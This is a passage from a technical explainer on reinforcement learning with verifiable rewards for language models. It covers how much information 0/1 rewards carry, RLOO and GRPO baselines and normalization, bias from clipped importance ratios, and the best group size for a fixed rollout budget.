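The bound holds only if the problem has a single correct final answer and the checker looks at nothing else. The checker must also make no random errors, because these would allow more reward patterns without adding information about the answer. The bound doesn't apply to programming, where many different programs can pass the same tests. Eight different programs could each pass or fail separately, so their rewards could carry up to 8 bits.

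The bound also assumes that the correct answer affects the update only through the rewards, which holds when the model writes its rollouts without access to the answer key. The bound counts only information about the answer. If one rollout reaches 12 by sound reasoning and another by unsound reasoning, both get the same reward.

The bound is lower than the entropy figures above, which give 8 bits for eight rewards at p = 0.5, because those figures apply to an observer who knows p but hasn't read the rollouts. An observer who has read them can see that the first four end in the same number, so any one of their rewards determines the other three. The update uses the text of the rollouts as well as the rewards, so the lower figure is the relevant one for single-answer problems.

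Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic difficulty in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. A mathematical question determines its answer, so the answer has zero Shannon entropy given the question. A reader with unlimited computing power would therefore learn nothing from the rewards. Mao and colleagues prefer to measure the information that a predictor with limited computing power can use. Computation can increase this usable information, even though it can't increase Shannon information.

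One version of the bound avoids this problem because it doesn't use probabilities. For a given set of rollouts, changing the answer key can produce at most M + 1 different updates. This limits how precisely the rewards can direct training, regardless of what the model could have inferred without them.

### Subtracting a baseline cannot add bits

According to the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, nothing computed from an observation can contain more information about an unknown than the observation itself does. Thinking Machines Lab applies this to a single rollout. The log-probability gradient depends only on the text and the model, so the advantage is the only part of the update that depends on the reward. The advantage is a single number that multiplies every coordinate of the gradient, even when there are billions of them.

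The argument also applies to a group. RLOO and GRPO compute all G advantages from the G rewards alone, so the advantages cannot contain more information about the correct answer than the rewards do.

The advantages rarely contain less information than the rewards, either. If a group has both right and wrong answers, the right ones have positive advantages and the wrong ones negative, so anyone could reconstruct the rewards from the signs. The exception is a zero-variance group, whose advantages are all zero whether the answers were all right or all wrong. An all-wrong group shows that the prompt is probably hard for the model, but the update discards this information. A trainer can still record the result and use it when choosing later prompts.

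A single advantage can carry more information than the single reward behind it. A reward has two possible values, while an RLOO advantage in a group of eight has fifteen, from −1 to +1 in steps of 1/7. A lone correct answer gets an advantage of 1, but each of seven correct answers gets 0.14. The extra information comes from the other seven rewards. All eight advantages are computed from the same eight rewards, so together they carry no more information than those rewards do. The comparison probably seems to create information because it turns each two-valued reward into a graded score.

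### Separating the prompt's difficulty from the answer's quality

A simple example, which is not from a published source, shows what the comparison does achieve. Suppose half of the training prompts are easy for the model, with p = 0.9, and half are hard, with p = 0.1. Half of all answers are then correct. For an observer who doesn't know which kind of prompt the model received, a reward is as uncertain as a coin toss and carries 1 bit. For an observer who does know, it carries only H(0.9) = H(0.1) = 0.47 bits. The other 0.53 bits are information about the prompt:

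1 bit = 0.53 bits about the prompt's difficulty + 0.47 bits about this answer.

Only the second part helps the model choose between possible answers to the prompt. REINFORCE uses both parts, either with no baseline or with one that is the same for every prompt, such as the 0.5 that *Asymmetric Advantage Modulation Calibrates Entropy Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) describes as standard practice for 0/1 rewards.

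The other answers in the group let the learner separate the two parts. One other reward gives 0.53 bits about the prompt's difficulty, three give 0.86 bits and seven give 0.99 bits, nearly the whole bit needed to tell an easy prompt from a hard one. After seven rewards, an eighth adds only 0.475 bits, of which 0.469 are about the answer. That is less than half the information the eighth reward would give alone, but 99% of it is about the answer, compared with 47% for a reward seen alone. The claim is right in the limited sense that the comparison makes a reward more specific to the answer, though it does not increase the number of bits.

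Subtracting the baseline applies this separation to the update. The average reward is 0.9 on easy prompts and 0.1 on hard ones, but the average RLOO advantage is zero on both. Of the total reward variance of 0.25, 0.16 comes from differences between prompts and 0.09 from differences between answers to the same prompt. Difficulty still affects the size of each advantage, but it no longer pushes all answers to easy prompts upward.

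The example also shows how much information the update loses from zero-variance groups. With groups of eight, about 43% have identical rewards, split evenly between all right and all wrong. Eight rewards carry 4.74 bits, and their advantages carry 0.43 bits less. Almost all of the lost information is about difficulty. These figures would differ for a real training set, which has a range of success rates, but the same division applies.

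### Why the rarer outcome gets the larger weight

For a group with k correct answers out of G, RLOO gives each correct answer an advantage of (G − k)/(G − 1) and each wrong one −k/(G − 1). GRPO gives them √((G − k)/k) and −√(k/(G − k)), respectively. In both cases, the less common outcome has the larger advantage in absolute terms. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026) proves this for GRPO with any two-valued reward and uses the size of the advantage to decide which past rollouts to train on again. The result does not hold for rewards that give partial credit.

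This weighting resembles the information in a surprising event. The table compares the two for a correct answer in a group of eight, with the surprise calculated from the group's success rate, k/8.

| Correct answers in the group | Surprise of a correct answer, in bits | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 2.65 |
| 2 of 8 | 2.00 | 0.86 | 1.73 |
| 4 of 8 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
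| 6 of 8 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.38 |

Both algorithms give more weight to more surprising successes, but not in proportion to the surprise. A lone correct answer is about sixteen times as surprising as one of seven, and both algorithms give it seven times the weight. RLOO's weight also cannot exceed 1, while the surprise of a success grows without limit as p approaches zero. Neither algorithm calculates information, and the resemblance is a by-product of subtracting the average. The weight also doesn't depend on why a success was rare, so a lucky guess after faulty reasoning gets the same large advantage as a new and valid solution.

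A group can contribute little overall even when one of its answers has a large weight. Zhu and colleagues calculate the mean squared RLOO advantage in a group as k(G − k)/(G − 1)². For groups of eight, it is 0.33 with four correct answers and 0.14 with one. Like the entropy, it is highest when half the answers are correct.

Zhu and colleagues also tested whether moving groups toward that point speeds up training. When most answers to a prompt failed, their method had the model continue from the beginning of a successful answer. When most succeeded, the model continued from the beginning of a failed one. The update covered only the newly written tokens. On mathematics, a 4-billion-parameter model reached its peak training score after 110 updates, compared with 211 for the baseline. It needed 186 when the method only made hard prompts easier, so much of the gain depended on also making easy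 prompts harder.

This fits the entropy argument, because prompts that the model nearly always gets right yield as little information as those it nearly always gets wrong. But it doesn't show that the amount of information caused the result. The number of right–wrong pairs, the size of the advantages and the share of groups with mixed rewards also peak at a success rate of one half, and the experiment changed them all together.

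### Few bits, but about the right thing

Models can improve a lot from very little of this information. In *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, Gernitis (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics for 100 updates, using four answers to each of four problems per update. Accuracy on held-out problems rose from 37.5% to about 52%. By the group bound, the 1,600 rewards could have provided at most 930 bits about the correct answers.

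A common explanation is that the bits are few but concern the task directly. Most of the information in ordinary text is about word choice, and little of it helps solve a particular problem, whereas a reward depends directly on whether the model succeeded. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) make a version of this argument in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. Features of an answer that matter for the reward vary with it, while irrelevant features do not. Over many fresh samples, the effects of the relevant features add up and the rest cancel out. A model trained to imitate written solutions gets no such signal to separate the two, so it has to learn both.

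Their experiment supports the idea that a small change can be enough. They froze a 7-billion-parameter model and used GRPO to train just 13 added parameters, which occupy 26 bytes, or 208 bits. The model's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 76% to 91%, while training the same number of parameters to imitate solutions reached only 83%. Training used about 90,000 rewards, far more than 208 bits could record in detail. Some of the gain may reflect the way the test was run, since another table in the paper lists the untrained model at 88.2%. Even so, the result suggests that the model already had most of the ability it needed and required only a small adjustment.

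An improvement that can be stored in a few bits can still be easier to find with richer feedback than a sparse reward. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, compressed the gains from reinforcement learning on a 4-billion-parameter model into a few kilobytes. They got the best results by training a large model on the rewards and then having it teach the small adapter token by token. Training the small adapter directly on the rewards lowered the accuracy they could guarantee by about 15% on average, which they attribute to the sparse reward.

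The success of small adapters is also weak evidence for the one-bit count. Gernitis compared one reward per answer, one per reasoning step and one per token, with the per-token rewards coming from a larger teacher model. If adapter size had to match the amount of information, the denser feedback should have needed larger adapters. But rank 1 did about as well as full fine-tuning with all three. With one reward per answer, accuracy was 55.0% for rank 1 and 55.3% for full fine-tuning. With one per token, it was 42.7% for rank 1 and 42.0% for full fine-tuning.

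Gernitis concludes that the capacity argument is false, but these runs were too short to show that. They produced fewer than 2.5 million tokens, so even the densest feedback may not have filled the smallest adapter. A rank-1 adapter for this model has about a million parameters, each of which can store about two bits by the estimate that Thinking Machines Lab cites.

Mao and colleagues give a more direct reason not to equate bits with improvement. They trained versions of the open model OLMo-2 with rewards decided by coin toss, which carry no information about which answers are correct. One version, starting at 13.5% on arithmetic word problems, gained 26.8 percentage points on average, and four of its eight runs ended between 59% and 77.5%. Across twelve versions from the same stage of training, however, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that 26.8-point gain. An earlier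 version gained 79.5 points from correct rewards and only 4.3 from random ones. Correct rewards clearly matter, but some models can improve from the update process alone, so a rise in score does not measure the information received.

The idea that reward bits are well aimed also holds only for whole answers. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the information a reward shares with any one token, given the text before it, cannot exceed that token's entropy. If the model was almost certain to write a token, the reward can carry very little information about that choice, yet GRPO gives the token the same advantage as one where the solution could have gone several ways. In one experiment that trained only on selected tokens from correct answers, training on the predictable tokens took 5.5 times as many updates to reach the same accuracy on AIME as training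 on the uncertain ones.

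## Where GRPO departs from the unbiased estimator

RLOO's average update equals the true gradient if the advantages are used unchanged and the answers come from the model being trained. GRPO divides the advantages by the group's standard deviation, which changes how much each prompt counts. In most large training runs, with either algorithm, the answers come from a slightly different copy of the model. The usual correction for that difference makes the average update equal the true gradient again only if the correction isn't clipped, and GRPO clips it.

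### What the division maximizes

In a very large group, the mean of the 0/1 rewards is close to p and their standard deviation is close to √(p(1 − p)). Dividing by the standard deviation therefore multiplies the prompt's gradient, ∇p, by

w(p) = 1/√(p(1 − p)).

This weight is 2 at p = 0.5 and 4.6 at p = 0.05 or p = 0.95. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, worked out which quantity has w(p)∇p as its gradient. It has to be a function of p whose derivative is w(p), and 2·arcsin(√p) is such a function:

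d/dp 2·arcsin(√p) = 2 · 1/√(1 − p) · 1/(2√p) = 1/√(p(1 − p)).

REINFORCE and RLOO maximize the success rate p averaged over prompts, while GRPO with large groups maximizes the average of 2·arcsin(√p), which runs from 0 to π. Both objectives rise when the model gets better at one prompt and no worse at the others, but they can move in opposite directions when it gets better at one and worse at another. Going from 5% to 10% on a prompt adds 0.19 to that prompt's arcsine term, while going from 50% to 55% adds only 0.10. If one prompt rose from 5% to 10% while another fell from 50% to 41%, the arcsine objective would go up although the average success rate went down. The curve is symmetric, so going from 90% to 95% also adds 0.19, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation favors prompts the model nearly always solves as much as those it nearly always fails.

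Other weightings give other objectives. Davis and Recht show that averaging the gradients of only the correct answers comes close to maximizing log p, and that dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation comes close to maximizing the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). They see no reason to prefer any of these to p. If one model can answer every question correctly with certainty, it is the best model under all of these objectives, and the choice affects only how training reaches it. The choice matters more when no model can do this, because the objective then determines which prompts the trained model does worse on.

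Even with the extra weight, a hard prompt contributes less to the update than a medium one in the earlier model with two possible answers. There, the gradient of p is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a medium prompt (p = 0.5) and 0.0475 for a hard one (p = 0.05). The hard prompt's average update is therefore 19% as long as the medium prompt's without dividing by the standard deviation, and 44% as long with the division and large groups.

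### Why small groups behave differently

GRPO divides by a standard deviation computed partly from the reward of the answer being rescaled. If p is 0.01, the true standard deviation is 0.0995, and dividing by it would give a correct answer an advantage of 9.95. But a correct answer in a group of eight raises the group's success rate to at least 1/8, and the standard deviation of a mixed group is never below 0.331. The larger divisor keeps the correct answer's advantage from exceeding √7, or 2.65. Averaging over more groups of eight doesn't remove this shortfall, so it is a bias relative to the arcsine objective.

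Davis and Recht derive the exact average update for any group size. With 0/1 rewards, it still points along ∇p for each prompt, because the text of an answer affects its advantage only through whether the answer is right. Only the weight on ∇p changes. Applying their formula gives these weights:

| Group size | Weight at p = 0.5 | Weight at p = 0.05 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
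| 8 | 1.86 | 2.47 | 1.33 |
| 64 | 1.98 | 4.34 | 2.19 |
| Very large | 2.00 | 4.59 | 2.29 |

With groups of two, dividing by the standard deviation doesn't reweight prompts. Every mixed group has one right and one wrong answer and a standard deviation of ½, so GRPO's advantages are +1 and −1, the same as RLOO's. With groups of eight, the hard prompt gets a third more weight than the medium one. The claim that GRPO strongly overweights very hard and very easy prompts therefore applies only to large groups.

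Measurements at G = 8 agree with this. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) tracked about 900 prompts through five GRPO runs of 120 updates. In groups with both right and wrong answers, the average multiplier 1/σ, where σ is the group's standard deviation, was 2.84 for prompts classed as unlearnable and 2.43 for easy ones, a difference of 17%. Bay and Yearick estimated the effect on Big-Math, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's known success rates on its 215,608 problems. In the large-group limit, dividing by σ raises the share of the total gradient that goes to prompts with success rates below 10% or above 90% from 13.9% to 24.7%. In their simulation with groups of eight, the share rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%.

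Dividing by the standard deviation causes more trouble when rewards allow partial credit. If four answers score 0.70 and four score 0.71, GRPO gives them advantages of −1 and +1, as if four had been wrong and four right, so a difference that may be grading noise affects the update as much as a real one. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, warns that dividing by a small standard deviation can make gradients unstable. Implementations usually add a small constant to the divisor, and Davis and Recht show that a larger constant moves the objective back toward p. With more than two reward values, the division can also change the direction of a single prompt's average update, because the rescaled advantage is no longer a linear function of the reward.

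### Training with and without the division

Liu, Chen and colleagues make the best-known case against dividing by the standard deviation in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025). They point out that reinforcement learning commonly normalizes advantages over a whole batch, which treats all prompts alike, while GRPO normalizes each question separately and so gives questions different weights, which they call a question-level difficulty bias. They also object that GRPO divides each answer's contribution by its length. A long wrong answer is then penalized less per token than a short one, which encourages long wrong answers. Their variant, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), drops both divisions, which leaves RLOO scaled by the constant (G − 1)/G.

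Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics with each version. The model trained with Dr. GRPO produced much shorter wrong answers and had about the same accuracy. But the experiment removed both divisions at once, and removing the division by length would be expected to shorten wrong answers, so the result is little evidence about the effect of dividing by the standard deviation.

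*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) isolates the effect of dropping the standard deviation when training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to state its confidence accurately. The change raised scores by 0.06 on average across tasks. That is a sizeable gain given that earlier methods score about 0.67 overall, but it comes from one model on an unusual task.

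Part of the argument for dividing by σ is that it helps with hard prompts. Bay and Yearick simulated 6,000 prompts with groups of eight answers for 150 updates. The hardest quarter of the prompts reached an average success rate of 0.99 under GRPO and 0.88 under Dr. GRPO. I would not rely much on this comparison, if only because σ never exceeds ½, so dividing by it at least doubles every update. Raising Dr. GRPO's learning rate might close part of the gap.

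Each simulated prompt also had its own parameter, so extra weight on one prompt did not hurt learning on the others. In a language model, all prompts share the same parameters.

The other argument is about step size. In every mixed group, GRPO's squared advantages average exactly 1, whether one answer in eight is right or four. RLOO's are smaller in the more lopsided group, so its updates shrink on prompts that the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves. Ge and Liang (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, link the variance of a prompt's rewards to the local curvature of the objective, which limits how large a step is safe. On this view, dividing by the standard deviation acts as an adaptive step size, and they prove that under mild conditions the normalized updates converge faster than unnormalized REINFORCE. In their experiments with 7-billion-parameter models, however, they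 found no statistically significant difference between the normalization schemes.

*ViRA* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports another near tie, from training agents to answer questions about very large photographs. Its method divides all advantages in a batch by one number, which changes the length of the step but not its direction. A version that compared answers to each image separately, much as RLOO does, solved 58.7% of the test sets, and GRPO solved 59.3%. With typical group sizes, GRPO's per-group division therefore seems to matter less than the dispute about it suggests, which fits the modest reweighting at G = 8.

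### A bias that depends on which groups are counted

The result in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers only groups with both right and wrong answers, so it doesn't contradict the proof for RLOO. Over all groups, as the paper states, the average error of the group mean is zero.

When p = 0.1 and each group has eight answers, about 43% of groups are all wrong. Their mean reward is 0, which is 0.1 too low. The mean reward in mixed groups averages 0.176, which is 0.076 too high. These errors average to zero over all groups, but the all-wrong groups have zero advantages and contribute nothing to the update. In the groups that remain, the baseline is on average too high for hard prompts and, by the same reasoning, too low for easy ones. When p is below 1/G, the baseline is too high in every mixed group, since a single success puts the group mean at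 1/G. Yang and colleagues prove that dividing by the standard deviation does not remove the problem for such prompts.

They conclude that correct answers to hard prompts get too little credit. For the prompt above, a correct answer's average advantage is 0.788 instead of the ideal 0.9. But 0.788 is almost exactly 7/8 of 0.9, and 7/8 is the constant factor introduced by the group mean, so the shortfall doesn't change the direction of the average update. The all-wrong groups don't bias the average update either, because their zeros belong in the average. If a trainer discards those groups and samples others instead, the prompt's average update gets larger but keeps its direction.

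Yang and colleagues also propose a remedy that keeps a running estimate of the model's overall accuracy. On prompts where the model's accuracy is below that estimate, the method gives correct answers more weight and wrong answers less. On easier prompts it does the opposite. Adding this method to GRPO raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average on five mathematics benchmarks from 46.5% to 48.7%, and an 8-billion-parameter model's from 49.6% to 52.5%. It also helped two GRPO variants and a Llama model. Replacing the running estimate with a fixed threshold of 0.5 still raised the smaller model's average to 47.8%.

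These gains are evidence that extra credit for rare successes can help, but weaker evidence that a bias was limiting GRPO's performance, because the remedy also introduces a bias. It weights right and wrong answers in a group differently, so the advantages no longer sum to zero.

### When a different model wrote the answers

Large training systems usually generate answers with one program and compute gradients with another. Han and Hu note that the two programs can assign different probabilities to the same token even with identical parameters. The parameters may also differ. Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, describe systems that keep generating while training continues, so a single rollout can contain text from several versions of the model.

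The model that generates the answers, called the sampler, produces answer y to prompt x with probability q(y | x). The standard correction multiplies each answer's gradient by the importance ratio w = π(y | x)/q(y | x), which makes the average update correct again by giving less weight to answers that the sampler produces too often. But the ratio for a whole answer is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If each of 10,000 tokens were 0.1% more likely under π than under q, the product would be about 22,000, and a few such answers would dominate the update. Trainers therefore clip the ratio to a range near 1, apply it to each token separately, or do both.

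Clipping has a side effect that the two-answer model makes visible. Suppose the trained model is right half the time and the sampler 40% of the time. The log-probability gradients are +0.5 and −0.5, and the ratios are 1.25 for the right answer and 0.833 for the wrong one. Without clipping, the average weighted gradient is

0.4 × 1.25 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.833 × 0.5 = 0,

so adding a constant to every reward changes nothing on average. Clipping the ratios to between 0.8 and 1.2 lowers the first one to 1.2, and the average becomes 0.24 − 0.25 = −0.01. Every point added to all rewards now shifts the average update by −0.01. Rewards of 1 and 0 give 0.24, close to the true gradient of 0.25. Rewards of 10 and 9 give 0.15, and rewards of 31 and 30 give −0.06, which makes the right answer less likely.

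Han and Hu remove this dependence by changing the target. In place of the average of reward times weighted gradient, they estimate the covariance of the two:

Cov(R, f(w)s) = E[R · f(w)s] − E[R] · E[f(w)s],

where f(w) is the clipped ratio and the averages are over the sampler's answers. In the example, the covariance is 0.244 for all three pairs of rewards. It is still not 0.25, because clipping has distorted the weights, but it depends only on differences between rewards. Without clipping, the second term vanishes and the covariance equals the policy gradient.

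RLOO estimates this covariance without bias when each answer has a single ratio. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so any amount that is the same in every answer's weighted gradient cancels out, including the unwanted average of −0.01. Subtracting that average separately would change nothing, and nobody could compute it for a language model, because that would require summing over all possible answers.

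### Why clipped token ratios leave a bias

GRPO gives each token its own ratio, as PPO does. Even without clipping, this only approximates the policy gradient, because each ratio corrects for the change in that token's probability since sampling but not for the change in the probability of the text before it. Han and Hu therefore measure token-level methods against this approximate gradient.

With clipping, an unwanted average like the −0.01 above arises at every position, and its value depends on the text so far. The total over an answer therefore varies with the answer's content and length. Subtracting the group mean cancels only what all the answers have in common. If the total correlates with the reward, for example because right answers tend to be longer, the average update contains an extra term equal to the covariance between the two. Han and Hu prove that this term is the whole bias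 and that it is generally not zero.

They recommend removing it with score centering, which Marek and Ryabinin introduced. This method subtracts, at each position, the average weighted gradient over all possible next tokens. The average can be computed because the vocabulary is finite. In practice, the sampler's 128 most probable tokens were enough. For whole-answer ratios, Han and Hu advise using the group mean alone.

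Han and Hu treat clipping as a fixed function of the ratio, but in PPO and GRPO the clipping rule also depends on the sign of the advantage, so their theorems describe a simplified GRPO. Whether an estimator is unbiased also depends on the chosen target. If a trainer leaves out the ratios, the whole-answer and token-level methods compute the same update, which is unbiased for only one of the two targets.

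Experiments suggest that the token-level bias matters most, at least when the sampler differs a lot from the model. Marek and Ryabinin point out that, without a correction, a constant reward of 1 still pulls the model toward the sampler. Since the sampler is a distorted copy of the model, each new copy repeats the distortion and the error compounds. When they slightly perturbed the sampler's weights while training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles, training was least stable with 0/1 rewards and no baseline, and most stable with group-centered rewards.

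Group centering reduces the pull toward the sampler but doesn't remove it. When an answer begins well, the expected advantage is positive, so the update still pulls the model toward the sampler. After a mistake, the update pushes the model away. Marek and Ryabinin trained a 30-billion-parameter model with group-centered rewards while storing the sampler's weights at lower and lower precision. When the reduction in precision was mild, training without correction was stable for 800 updates and did as well as the corrected versions. As precision fell further, training became less stable and score centering outperformed the methods based on importance ratios.

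## Measured gradient error and the best group size for a fixed budget

An estimator that equals the true gradient on average can still be far from it in any one update. The gradient error, the mean squared distance between the estimate and the true gradient, depends partly on how the trainer divides its rollouts among prompts. With a budget of N = 512 rollouts per update, the trainer could sample 2 answers to each of 256 prompts, 64 answers to each of 8, or something in between. Larger groups give a more accurate baseline but mean fewer prompts, which may represent the training data poorly. Gong and colleagues derived the best group size for RLOO and measured it on language models.

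### Three sources of error

With B prompts and G answers to each, RLOO's gradient error is

gradient error = c₁/B + c₂/(BG) + c₃/(BG(G − 1)).

The formula follows from the pairwise form of the estimate. Its three terms come from the choice of prompts, the randomness of the answers and the errors in the baseline. These three sources are uncorrelated, so the terms add up.

The constant c₁ measures how much prompts differ, as the mean squared distance between each prompt's true gradient and the average of these gradients. Only more prompts can reduce this part of the error, because even an unlimited number of answers to eight prompts would give the gradient for those eight, not for the whole training set.

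The constant c₂ measures how much the contributions of different answers to the same prompt vary when the baseline is the prompt's true expected reward. This part of the error falls as the total number of rollouts grows, however the trainer divides them among prompts. The constant c₃ measures the error added by estimating the baseline from the group. It is the average over prompts of Var(r) · E‖s‖² + ‖∇J‖², the expression from the earlier formula for a single prompt's extra error.

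Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, isolated the effect of having fewer prompts. They computed a baseline for each prompt in advance, from eight separate rollouts, so larger groups could not improve it. At several checkpoints (saved copies) of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, sampling eight answers per prompt consistently gave a higher gradient variance than sampling one answer each from eight times as many prompts. The gap was wider when the prompts came from several domains instead of only mathematics, as one would expect if c₁ is larger for more varied prompts. But the comparison doesn't count the eight extra rollouts used to compute each baseline, so it doesn't show that one answer per prompt is best when the baselines have yet to be computed.

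Zhou and colleagues measured how the choice of baseline affects gradient error, using 500 arithmetic questions and three versions of a half-billion-parameter Qwen model. They compared the group baseline with no baseline and with the true expected reward at equal group sizes. Using no baseline gave the largest error in every case. The group baseline's error was already close to that of the true expected reward with groups of eight, and the two were nearly indistinguishable with groups of 32 or 64.

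### The best size for a fixed budget

If the budget N = BG is fixed, then B = N/G, and the gradient error becomes

(1/N) · [c₁G + c₂ + c₃/(G − 1)].

The c₂ term no longer depends on the group size. Splitting c₁G into c₁ + c₁(G − 1) gives

(1/N) · [c₁ + c₂ + c₁(G − 1) + c₃/(G − 1)].

The last two terms have the product c₁c₃ for every G, and two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal. Setting c₁(G − 1) equal to c₃/(G − 1) gives the best group size,

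G* = 1 + √(c₃/c₁),

and the smallest possible error, (c₁ + c₂ + 2√(c₁c₃))/N.

G* does not depend on the budget N, so with twice the budget it is best to use twice as many prompts and keep the group size the same. If all prompts had the same gradient, c₁ would be zero and a single group of N answers would be best. G* is never below 2, because c₃ includes the mean squared length of the prompts' gradients, which is at least c₁.

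Zhou and colleagues earlier derived a similar rule from an approximation that replaces G(G − 1) with G². Their best size is √(c₃/c₁), one less than with G(G − 1). They used each constant's largest value over all settings of the model's parameters, so their best size stays the same throughout training. Gong and colleagues use the values at the current parameters and find that the best size changes as the model learns.

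The formula assumes that the trainer draws prompts with replacement. Trainers usually go through the data without repeats, which multiplies the c₁ term by about 1 − B/m for a training set of m prompts. This makes little difference unless each update covers a large share of the data.

### Measurements on five tasks

Gong and colleagues estimated the constants after 150 training updates. For four of the five tasks, they used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and 3,200 prompts, with 3,200 answers to each. For DAPO-Math-17k, a collection of competition mathematics, they used Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 640 prompts, with 640 answers to each. The first three tasks in the table come from Reasoning Gym, which generates problems automatically.

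| Task | c₃/c₁ | Best group size G* | c₃/c₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base conversion | 6.97 | 3.6 | 0.93 |
| Decimal arithmetic | 28.20 | 6.3 | 1.01 |
| Prime factorisation | 40.87 | 7.4 | 0.91 |
| GSM8K | 290.93 | 18.1 | 0.92 |
| DAPO-Math-17k | 507.31 | 23.5 | 0.93 |

To save computation, the measurements cover only the parameters in the last four of the network's 28 transformer blocks, so the ratios for the whole network could differ. The difference between the GSM8K and DAPO-Math-17k results reflects different models as well as different problems.

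On both sets, the prompts' true gradients differ very little compared with the noise in a single answer, so giving up some prompts for a better baseline is worthwhile. Base conversion has the smallest ratio even though its prompts look much alike. This may be because its answers are less noisy, which would lower c₃, but the measurements don't test this.

If right and wrong answers have gradients of the same average squared length, and the true gradient is short compared with those of individual answers, c₂ and c₃ should be nearly equal. The measured values of c₃/c₂ are close to 1, which gives some support to the earlier calculation of noise by success rate. This support is limited because, if wrong answers always had longer gradients, c₂ would exceed c₃ on easy prompts and fall below it on hard ones, and the two effects could cancel in the average.

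### How much the choice matters

Only the ratios between the constants affect the shape of the error curve, so c₁ can be set to 1. For GSM8K, c₃ is then 291 and c₂ is 291/0.92, or about 316. With groups of eight, N times the gradient error is 8 + 316 + 291/7 = 366, which is 4% more than the 351 at the best size. The table gives the same comparison for other sizes and two other tasks.

| Group size | Base conversion | GSM8K | DAPO-Math-17k |
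|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +20% | +73% | +78% |
| 4 | +0.3% | +19% | +21% |
| 8 | +20% | +4% | +6% |
| 16 | +74% | +0.1% | +0.6% |
| 32 | +188% | +2% | +0.4% |
| 64 | +420% | +10% | +4% |

Since the error is proportional to 1/N, these percentages also show how many more rollouts a poor group size would need to match the best one. On GSM8K and DAPO-Math-17k, any group size from 8 to 32 gives an error within 6% of the minimum. The c₂ term, which doesn't depend on group size, accounts for 90% of the minimum error on GSM8K but only 54% on base conversion, where groups of 64 would need more than five times as many rollouts as groups of four to reach the same error.

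The increase over the minimum error is c₁(G − G*)²/(N(G − 1)). Because of the G − 1 in the denominator, a group that is too small adds more error than one that is too large by the same number of answers. On GSM8K, where the best size is 18, groups of 8 have 4.1% more error than the minimum and groups of 28 have 1.0% more. The baseline gets worse quickly as a small group shrinks, while the error from having fewer prompts grows only in proportion to G. The asymmetry disappears when sizes are compared by ratio, because halving G − 1 from its best value adds exactly as much error as doubling it.

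In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics with either 1,024 or 2,048 rollouts per update, and compared groups of 8 with groups of 16 at each budget. Both group sizes gave similar accuracy curves and gradient lengths, which is consistent with a flat error curve. However, the experiment does little to show where the minimum lies. With the constants for GSM8K or DAPO-Math-17k, moving from 8 to 16 would change the gradient error by only 4% or 5%, which would be hard to detect in a training curve.

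### Estimating the best size during training

Because the best group size varies with the task and the stage of training, Gong and colleagues have the trainer estimate it repeatedly. The trainer samples a pilot batch of b prompts with g answers each before the first update, after 25 and 50 updates, and every 50 updates after that. It estimates c₁ and c₃ from this batch and uses the resulting group size until the next pilot. They added the pilot after 25 updates because the estimated best size tended to be larger for the initial model than later in training. The updates use separate rollouts so that the choice of group size and the gradient estimate don't depend on the same random draws.

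The difficulty is in estimating c₁. It is the variance of the prompts' true gradients, but the pilot provides only a noisy estimate of each gradient, and this noise makes the prompts look more different than they are. The simplest estimate of c₁, the variance of the noisy gradients, is on average too high by

c₂/g + c₃/(g(g − 1)).

With the GSM8K ratios and 32 answers per prompt, this estimate averages 11.2 when the true c₁ is 1. Using it would lead to groups of about 6 instead of 18, and the gradient error would be 8% above the minimum.

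The trainer can remove this bias by estimating it from the pilot and subtracting it. Here it would subtract about 10 from a noisy number that averages about 11, so the result is often close to zero and can be negative. A tiny estimate of c₁ makes the ratio c₃/c₁, and therefore the group size, enormous. If the estimate is zero or negative, the trainer uses the largest group it is allowed. Gong and colleagues prove that, for a reasonably large pilot, this happens about half the time or more if the true c₁ is small enough. The original bias guarded against this by keeping the denominator away from zero.

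Their solution, a pessimistic estimator, subtracts the bias but allows for the remaining uncertainty. For each possible group size, the trainer estimates the gradient error and adds a penalty proportional to the standard error of that estimate. It then picks the size with the lowest total. It also replaces a negative estimate of c₁ with zero. The result is roughly

G = 1 + √((estimate of c₃ + k · its standard error) / (estimate of c₁ + k · its standard error)),

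where k is 1.28 in the experiments. Suppose that, on the GSM8K scale, the corrected estimate of c₁ is −1 with a standard error of 2. Without the penalty, the trainer would use the largest allowed group, perhaps 64. With it, the denominator is 0 + 1.28 × 2 = 2.56, and the group size is about 12 if the uncertainty in c₃ is negligible. Groups of 12 have 1% more gradient error than the minimum, compared with 10% for groups of 64.

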